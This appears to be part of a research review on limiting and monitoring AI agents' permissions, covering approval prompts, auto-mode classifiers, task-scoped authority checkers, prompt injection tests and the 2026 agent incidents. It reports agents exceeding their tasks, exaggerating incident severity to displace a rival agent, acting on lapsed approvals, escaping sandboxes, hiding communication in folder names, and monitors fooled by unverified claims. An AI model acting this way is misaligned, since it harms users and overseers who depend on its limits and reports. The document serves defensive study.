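| Approval prompt | A command or description, and what the person remembers of the task | Often, what the command will do |
| Classifier gate | The user's messages and the agent's calls | Most of what those calls returned |
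| Authority limited to one task | The tool, target and values, and a list of what the task allows | Anything the list's author left out |

### Sandboxes, credentials and tool lists

A sandbox allows or blocks an agent's actions according to where they reach. The sandbox of OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default, and Claude Code's allows access only to approved domains, according to *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). These limits hold whatever the model is trying to do. But each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, and a task that needs the network or the host computer requires loosening the sandbox's limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that letting an agent run commands in a sandbox without asking the user is only as safe as the sandbox's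 configuration.

A credential decides by role, and the role is often the agent's instead of the user's. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. Let R be the set of pairs (s, x) in which s may access x. The agent becomes a confused deputy when

(user, salaries) ∉ R but (agent, salaries) ∈ R

The database checks only the agent's key, so it returns the salaries. Checking the user's rights as well would prevent this, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because its founder was allowed to delete the volume.

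A tool allowlist permits or blocks a call based on the tool's name. Mellafe Zuvic found that when a model requests a tool in the LangChain toolkit, the software looks up the name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the function. Developers can attach code that records the call, but by default that code cannot block it.

To separate holding a tool from being authorized for a particular use of it, Mellafe Zuvic built a check called ScopeGate. It asks four questions about each call:

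1. Does a rule cover this tool?
2. Are the account, customer or address on an approved list?
3. Is the amount a real number below the ceiling?
4. Does the call carry a key that stops the same payment from going through twice, if the rule requires one?

ScopeGate refuses the call if any answer is no or the check itself fails. In a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate refused the identical request. It also refused 48 disguised or malformed requests and 29 from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a small control test. An early version accepted an amount that was not a number, because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not flag it as too high.

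The operator has to supply the approved list, because if the model could add accounts to it, so could anyone whose text the model reads. Approved lists suit payments because a merchant can list in advance the accounts it pays, although a payment to a new supplier will fail until someone adds the account.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four popular agent frameworks and found that three had no built-in way to confine an agent to its task and the fourth had only a partial one.

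### Approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a plan gives them more to disagree with.

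In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the habituation that researchers found among Android users. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was comparing the testers with its own product.

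A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in the script to run.

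Fewer permission prompts do not necessarily mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the overall course of the work instead of individual commands. Designing software to learn from past approvals still calls for caution, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure.

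*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission designs with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

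| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants who wrote rules set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. The reason the rules did worst is unclear from the study, because the designs differed in several ways and Yan recruited some later participants only for the rules group.

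When someone understands a request and approves it, the action also becomes part of the agent's assignment. Even among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan's blocking rate therefore understates how well prompts kept the agents to what people wanted. This defence of prompts is weaker when people don't understand what they are approving.

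People blocked far more in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, probably in part because Yan described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that most permission prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

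### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It handles a call in one of three ways:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do calls covered by a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
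2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking. If it flags the call, it processes the same information again, this time with written reasoning. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

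The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without those results, however, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job the user never named looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

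In the first tests Anthropic published, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so adding the second stage reduces interruptions but makes the system somewhat less safe.

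In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The classifier has to infer what the user has authorized from a few words. A written assignment should make that easier. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that stating the scope explicitly helps.

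In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic's other comparisons are less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

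In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test shows little about how well auto mode's classifier works. The effect of a permission check is clearer in Codex, where OpenAI's automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

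Auto mode lets agents read files without review, so it is unlikely to stop them from opening private files they don't need. Such unnecessary reading was the most common form of authorization drift for most models. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and it recommends isolated environments. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

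### Judging a command by its effects

The text of a shell command may not reveal what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a project's standard clean-up command before rebuilding the software. The same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines the clean-up in its own file.

The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, executes the command and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which network connections it attempted. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

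Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. These tasks favour a system that observes effects, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harm on a broader benchmark, 6.7% compared with at least 14.8% for the others.

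Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, so it normally disables outbound network access. It could report an attempt to contact a hosting company, but it could not test the deletion of a remote database and then undo it.

### Authority limited to one task

Another approach is to write rules for what the task allows and check every tool call against them. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules from the user's request. Each rule names a tool and the argument values it may take, and deterministic software blocks any call that no rule allows.

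Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, a chat service, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the call fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

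The same planted text could fool the model that updates the rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new versions. Let A(π) be the set of calls that a set of rules π allows. An update from π to π′ takes effect automatically only if

A(π′) ⊆ A(π)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether an update to the permissions would allow any new call. If it would, the update cannot take effect without approval.

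On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the approval step cannot have contributed. The reduction came from enforcing sensible rules written by a language model. The initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. Both the agent and the rule writer ran on the older GPT-4o, and recent models mostly resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

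Only 6% of updates in this test needed approval, so users would avoid most interruptions. Users might also give these prompts more attention because they concern a new permission instead of a single command, but the test didn't involve real users. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized an earlier version of Progent because planted text could lead it to relax its own rules. The approval requirement addresses this, but the criticism that Progent is only as good as its rules still applies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task requires, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

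*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent holds a grant that specifies its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many times it may pass the work on. A reference monitor lets a call run only if it matches every part of its agent's grant. An agent can pass on only authority it already has, and if the user cancels the original task, every grant derived from that task stops working.

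For example, one agent might summarize a confidential contract and have another format the text. The formatter is allowed only to return the result to the user. If a clause in the contract contains an instruction to send the terms to an outside address, the monitor blocks the formatter from doing so because that address isn't one of its permitted destinations.

Out of 45 attacked cases, one small model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and another in 44, and the monitor stopped every attempt. In longer conversations between agents, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked cases without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. The agents still completed all the harmless tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

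Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data cannot stop the remaining leaks without also blocking harmless transmissions. If a harmless comment and one containing a secret are otherwise the same, the monitor must allow both or block both. In their tests, a monitor that checked the content stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate transmissions.

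A plain list of allowed destinations did no worse than DelegateGuard at preventing leaks. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, where an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. It refused all ten actions, while the list permitted them. Its protection still depends on whoever writes the original grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

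### Paired replay

Comparisons of permission systems usually run the agent again under each one. Because a model's choices vary between runs, one system may look safer only because the agent happened to request something harmless. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoids this with paired replay. The agent reads a planted instruction and makes one request. Hagverdiyev saves that request and submits it under each policy, restoring the environment to the same starting point each time.

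The method separates two events. Let q be the request, t the task, I_t the set of actions the task authorizes, and π the policy. Then

C(q, t) = 1 if q ∉ I_t, and 0 otherwise

H(q, π, t) = C(q, t) if the request runs under π, and 0 otherwise

C, which Hagverdiyev calls compromise, is 1 if the request exceeded the task's authority. H, harmful execution, is 1 if such a request also ran. If an agent is asked to summarize a report but requests its deletion, C is 1 under every policy, and H is 1 only if the service deletes the report.

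Hagverdiyev compared four policies in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. One policy was a broad credential with no limits on actions or resources. The other three limited the agent to the actions and resources the task needed. One used an ordinary token, one tied the token to a secret key so that a thief couldn't use it, and one consulted a separate policy program.

| Model | Valid requests and decisions | Exceeded the task | Ran with the broad credential | Ran under each limited policy |
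|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

The limited policies didn't make the models less likely to overstep, but they prevented the consequences and blocked no requests that the task allowed. With the broad credential, 405 excessive requests failed for other reasons, and a less careful comparison might have counted them as stopped by a limited policy.

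Hagverdiyev regards the zeros as expected, because the limited policies enforce the same boundary that defines an excessive request. The more elaborate policies did no better than the ordinary token, but the main experiment didn't include the token theft that one of them guards against. The share of agents that continued safely after a refusal ranged from 54% to 100%, depending on the model and policy, but the experiment didn't measure whether they finished the task correctly.

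The models were small, and a researcher had written the correct limits for every task. Limits on actions and resources also don't restrict how often an agent repeats a permitted action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the policy allowed both payments.

### Kanchi's monitor and judge

Kanchi also used the security-incident queue, where two agents compete, to test two ways of enforcing assignments. In this version, both agents could finish on time, so any missed deadline was avoidable.

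One defence was a reference monitor that looked up each call's target in the written record of assignments and blocked the call if the target belonged to the rival. The other was a judge, a smaller language model that received the call, the name of the agent making it and the same record. Kanchi ran 40 episodes for each combination of model and defence.

| Model | Crossings: no defence / monitor / judge | Rival's missed deadlines: no defence / monitor / judge |
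|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 / 0 / 0 | 14 / 0 / 0 |

The monitor's count of crossings had to be zero, because every crossing is by definition outside D and the monitor runs only actions that the record places inside D. Any other result would have meant a programming error.

The fall in missed deadlines was not guaranteed in the same way, because the agents could have found other ways to delay each other. They also finished more of their own work. With the monitor, both agents met their deadlines in all 40 episodes for every model. Without a defence, they did so in 16 episodes for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek. The one remaining missed deadline occurred under the judge, because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which its assignment let it change.

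The judge allowed no crossings, which is a real finding because a model could have allowed some. By Kanchi's main definition, it also blocked no legitimate calls. But in a separate demonstration it blocked a change that would have helped the rival, so it seems to have relied on whose resource a call named. The judge added 10 to 30 model calls per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each, while the monitor added none. With a clear record of ownership, the judge had no advantage over the monitor.

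### Can permissions be cut to the size of a task?

Kanchi considers it impossible to fit permissions to every task at scale, and Kanchi's experiment suggests that organizations may not need to. The monitor kept each agent to its assignment by checking calls as they came in, without narrowing the agents' permissions.

The check works only if every call passes through it. If an agent sends its own web request with a token it has found, as happened at PocketOS, a check on its official tools will miss the request. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend combining their monitor with network limits that stop agents from opening direct connections. Narrower credentials are still worth having for calls that get past the monitor.

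The check itself is fast, and DelegateGuard takes only one or two microseconds per decision. Writing the assignment in a form that software can check is much harder. Kanchi, Hagverdiyev, and Tran-Truong and colleagues all supplied correct limits in the tests that produced their results of zero. Progent has a model write the limits, but its guarantee covers only how the rules grow, not whether the initial rules were correct.

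How well a permission system can work depends on how precisely people describe what they want. Hagverdiyev cites results for PAuth, which derives limits from the wording of a request. PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without asking the user when the requests were fully specified, but only 71 when they kept their original wording. In Yan's study, participants who chose "ask" for most of their rules preferred to decide case by case.

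Kanchi's claim is therefore convincing for credentials that administrators issue by hand, and for tasks whose needs become clear only during the work. It is too pessimistic about recurring jobs with a few well-defined tools, such as issuing refunds or scheduling meetings, where one set of rules can cover thousands of tasks. Coding agents are harder to limit because a single shell command can do almost anything, and a rule that lets an agent run the project's own scripts also allows whatever those scripts do.

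## Harm from actions that are both permitted and assigned

If an agent's permissions exactly matched each task, they would block all unassigned actions but still allow harm from the assigned work itself. Such harm can occur when the agent doesn't know a fact that makes an action wrong, reports something false, takes steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, or acts on an approval that lapses before the action takes effect.

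### Facts the agent cannot see

Suppose a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a file called Team Reference Sheet, and the agent shares all three. The last file is a planning document with guidance on pay. Human resources (HR) had put it there temporarily, and only HR and managers may read it. Neither the file names nor the tool's replies showed this.

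Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, use this example to define a class of failures in which the user asked for the action and it suits the request, but it breaks a company rule that depends on facts the agent has not received. One could place the sharing outside D by the reasoning applied to the Tymshare billing file, since the user had no right to give away an HR document. But a check that compared the call with the request would still allow the sharing, because the request covers the whole folder.

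Wu and Gong's benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones. The risky cases fall into eight categories, such as writing to a lawyer whose engagement has ended or deleting an email thread that matters to a legal dispute. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The system prompt included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky runs, even though the models still had no information about which files and people the rules applied to. With the rules added, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

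Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel. It holds a graph of the organization, with people, documents, projects and groups as its nodes and labels such as who may read a document. When the agent tries to send, share or delete something, Sentinel takes five steps:

1. It translates the call into changes to the graph, such as a new link from a document to its recipient.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the graph.
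3. It applies the changes to the copy.
4. It checks the copy against seven rules.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification.

In the onboarding case, the copy gains a link from the Team Reference Sheet to David Liu. One rule lets only people with HR roles receive HR documents, so Sentinel blocks the call. Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. If the agent reads an internal financial report and later emails a summary to an outside partner, Sentinel links the report to the partner and blocks the email, even though it allowed the agent to read the report.

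Wu and Gong compared Sentinel with a simple filter that searches visible content for signs such as dollar amounts and words about pay. They tested both on records of completed runs, which human reviewers had labelled.

| | Content filter | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |
| Violations caught | 122 of 304 | 267 of 304 |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 |

In ten of the 37 cases that count as misses, Sentinel had asked for clarification instead of blocking the call.

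Sentinel had a large advantage in this test, because Wu and Gong supplied every fact it needed in the graph. A real company would have to assemble the graph from staff directories, file systems and other records, and keep it current. In a separate experiment that started from perfect detection, removing a random fifth of the graph's entries cut the share of violations caught to 80% on average, and removing half cut it to 52%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a checker needs such facts, but it is little help in predicting how well Sentinel would work with the records companies actually have.

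### False reports

In Kanchi's security-incident queue, two agents need the same slot to resolve their incidents. The system gives the slot to the incident with the highest severity, even if another incident already holds it. Each agent may set the severity of its own incident. Suppose agent A's incident warrants severity 2, agent B's warrants 3, and B holds the slot. If A raises its own incident to 4, the slot passes to A and B has to wait. A has changed nothing that belongs to B, so both the reference monitor and the judge allow the call.

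Kanchi gave each incident a warranted severity, so a program could detect exaggeration. In 240 episodes with one of the two defences, it found five exaggerations. With the monitor, GLM-5 exaggerated twice and DeepSeek V3.2 once. With the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exaggerated twice, once making its rival miss a deadline. These cases show that agents can take this route, but there are too few to estimate how often they would. The schedule left both agents time to spare, so a tighter one might have produced more missed deadlines.

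An employer could reasonably say that the assignment was to record the true severity, so recording a false one would fall outside D. But enforcing that version of D requires knowing the true severity, and the written record of assignments shows only who is assigned each incident.

Another approach is to change the allocation rule so that agents gain nothing by lying. Economists have designed such rules for matching people with jobs or school places, where each participant submits a ranking. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language model agents gave truthful rankings considerably more often than human subjects in comparable settings. However, a rule under which nobody can gain by lying did not always produce more truthful rankings than a rule without that guarantee. The approach also fits the incident queue poorly, because both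 agents want the slot first and they misreport severity, which is a fact rather than a preference. It would be simpler to have someone without a stake in the slot set the severity.

### Permitted steps that add up

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 are each within the first limit but together exceed the second. In another example, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The check runs when the known losses are $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000. Every step follows its instructions, but the account gets an automatic quote despite losses of $285,000.

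A running total would stop the third purchase, and repeating the check before the quote would catch the account. Kurady and colleagues don't measure how often such cases occur, but Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) do for one task in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. In this task, an agent shares calendar information, and the user has consented to sharing only a limited total. An agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the running total kept the agent within the limit in all 60 runs and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent running Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

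Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations are much harder to detect. In their example, an assistant may tell others when a user is free but not why the user is busy. The same slots are free in two runs, but the assistant offers slot 10 when a particular busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both offers are true and neither mentions the interview, but someone who knew the pattern could infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

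For a run t, let q(t) be the request, f(t) the free and busy slots, and o(t) what the assistant offers. The rule is that for any two runs t and t′,

if q(t) = q(t′) and f(t) = f(t′), then o(t) = o(t′)

A single run can't break this rule, because a run compared with itself always has the same offer. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore misses every violation, however capable it is.

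The result assumes that the purpose leaves the assistant some choice in what it discloses, since otherwise no violation is possible. It also makes the more demanding assumption that the monitor raises no false alarms. Most companies would accept a few false alarms, and the proof doesn't show how many they would need to accept to catch a useful share of violations. The result doesn't apply to spending limits and other totals, which a monitor can check within a single run. An auditor who compares runs needs many of them to reach even a statistical conclusion, because agents often choose partly at random and two offers can differ by chance.

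Pandey and colleagues gave nine models such pairs of runs, one action at a time. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one harmless control trial. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. These trials don't measure how often agents leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 scheduling runs.

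The harm in this example is easier to prevent than to detect. If the scheduling assistant receives only the free and busy slots, its offers can't depend on why the user is busy. The user loses some convenience, because the assistant can no longer tell which appointments would be easy to move.

### Approvals that lapse

Suppose an agent has approval to release a new version of some software, but the owner withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing the release. A check of the software and its destination still passes because neither has changed, and the release goes out. The action was inside D when the agent planned it but not when it took effect.

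*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, for example when someone rewrote a script after the user had approved it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. The vendors fixed all 17, so this kind of harm comes partly from ordinary bugs in approval software. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

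Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost authority. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through each of 18 tasks, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal in some runs, a notice in others, and a tool for checking the current status in others. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorized.

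| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. The high numbers without a signal are partly unavoidable because the agent had no way to discover some of the changes. The difference between the other two columns is more informative. The three strongest models almost always respected a withdrawal they knew about, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked for one. It used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5.5.

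Even an agent that checks for approval can make an unauthorized change, because the owner may withdraw the approval between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the service verify the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Services with this protection made no unauthorized changes, which was expected because they enforced the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to score them. The added check took less than a millisecond on average.

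This protection can also block harmless work. In one test, an approval was valid only for the exact version of a support ticket the approver had seen. Changing a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval, which led to three or four refusals for each model.

### Checking effects instead of names

Kanchi suggests that a checker should consider what an action will do, not only who owns the resource it names. Sentinel is one such checker, but Kanchi leaves open whether the approach can work when agents compete.

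The checker needs facts that don't come from the agent it is checking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, LeanGuard, that takes them from the service's own records. If someone plants a claim that a customer has approved a charge, LeanGuard ignores it and requires confirmation from the customer through a trusted channel. Sankar and colleagues also proved that LeanGuard applies its rules exactly as written, though the proof can't show that the rules or the records are correct.

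Claims that pass through other software are risky even without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave monitoring models a note stating that a risky action was authorized, with or without a label marking the claim as unverified. Removing the label raised the approval rate from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary summaries and memory notes often dropped the label. After a claim had passed through both, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims wasn't a reliable fix, since some models still approved them and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim.

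In Kanchi's simulation, the true severity of each incident is known in advance, but assessing severity may be the agent's job in a real queue. There may then be no independent rating until someone reviews the incident.

Harm to a rival is also a poor test of wrongdoing. An agent that correctly raises its incident's severity takes the slot and delays the rival by as much as an agent that exaggerates. A checker that measured only the effect on the rival would have to block both or allow both, so it must also check whether the report is true. Sentinel avoids this problem because it checks only whether the result would break a written rule, not whether it would cause harm. It would not have saved the lease in the mailbox example unless someone had marked that message as important.

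LeanGuard prevents much more legitimate work in some settings than in others. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, while agents with it made none. The share of tasks completed fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be chance. In a test with attackers, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read. LeanGuard also blocks any tool whose effects it can't model, including general shell commands, which would make it hard to use with coding agents.

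Stricter checking can make harmless tasks fail. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares a guard that blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked with one that blocked 32.2%. In 101 harmless episodes (8.1%), the stricter guard blocked an authorized call and never let it through, and 100 of those episodes failed. The other guard had no such cases. Having a second model review flagged calls helps only somewhat. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), this review took a median of 3.6 seconds per decision, and about a third of harmless tasks still had a flagged call.

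False alarms matter more when real violations are rare. About half of the PhantomPolicy runs contained a violation. Sentinel caught 88% of these and raised false alarms in 1.7% of the harmless runs, though that figure rests on only five cases. If one run in 1,000 at a company contained a violation, Sentinel would catch about 88 of the 100 violations in 100,000 runs and raise about 1,700 false alarms, or roughly 19 for each violation caught. If people had to review every alarm, they would probably go back to approving without reading. So it makes sense to reserve these checks for effects that are hard to undo, such as sending a file outside the company, and to rely on backups and delays for the rest.

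## What monitoring sees when every call is allowed

Monitors look for signs of trouble in an agent's activity and raise an alarm or stop the run. They can examine three kinds of record. Network traffic shows which machines the agent's sandbox connects to and how much data it sends. The action log contains the agent's tool calls and their results. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model produces between calls, which may explain what it is about to do and why.

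A live monitor checks each call before it runs and can block it, as auto mode's classifier does. Offline monitoring reviews stored transcripts hours or months later. It cannot prevent anything in those runs, but it can examine each run as a whole.

### What each kind of action leaves behind

| Record | Isolation break | Unassigned action |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | A connection that the sandbox should have made impossible | Ordinary traffic to a service the agent may use |
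| Action log | Probing of the sandbox, exploit code, errors and crashes | A well-formed call with a valid key |
| Written reasoning | A plan to get out | Sometimes a doubt about permission, or an argument that the action is fine |

Breaking out of isolation produces signals that ordinary work rarely does. If a sandbox is supposed to be offline, even one connection to a public address is suspicious, whatever the agent's task. Exploits also tend to cause crashes. The package server that OpenAI's agents took over later crashed, and Mythos Preview's failed escapes in SandboxEscapeBench typically ended in a sandbox crash.

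An agent that uses permitted tools for something outside its task leaves weaker signals than one that exploits a bug. When OpenAI's agents built a message board out of folder names, their traffic went to a server they were supposed to use. The PocketOS deletion was one valid request to the company that hosted the database. The action log contains the evidence, including the agent's search through unrelated files for a token, but a monitor has to compare the log with the assigned task to recognize the problem.

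An agent's written reasoning can make that comparison easy. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized. But a model may not write anything like this, or it may wrongly conclude in its reasoning that it has permission.

Monitoring can catch a permitted call when the permission itself is a mistake. In Anthropic's four incidents, the agents were permitted to connect to the internet, but the operators believed they couldn't. A network monitor set to flag any internet connection would have raised an alarm at the first one. Anthropic wrote in July that checking every access path beforehand and watching the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The same alarm would have been useless at AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access.

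### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Case | Began | Found | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic's search of stored transcripts |
| The incident with an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, after assembling transcripts for METR |
| The Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic |

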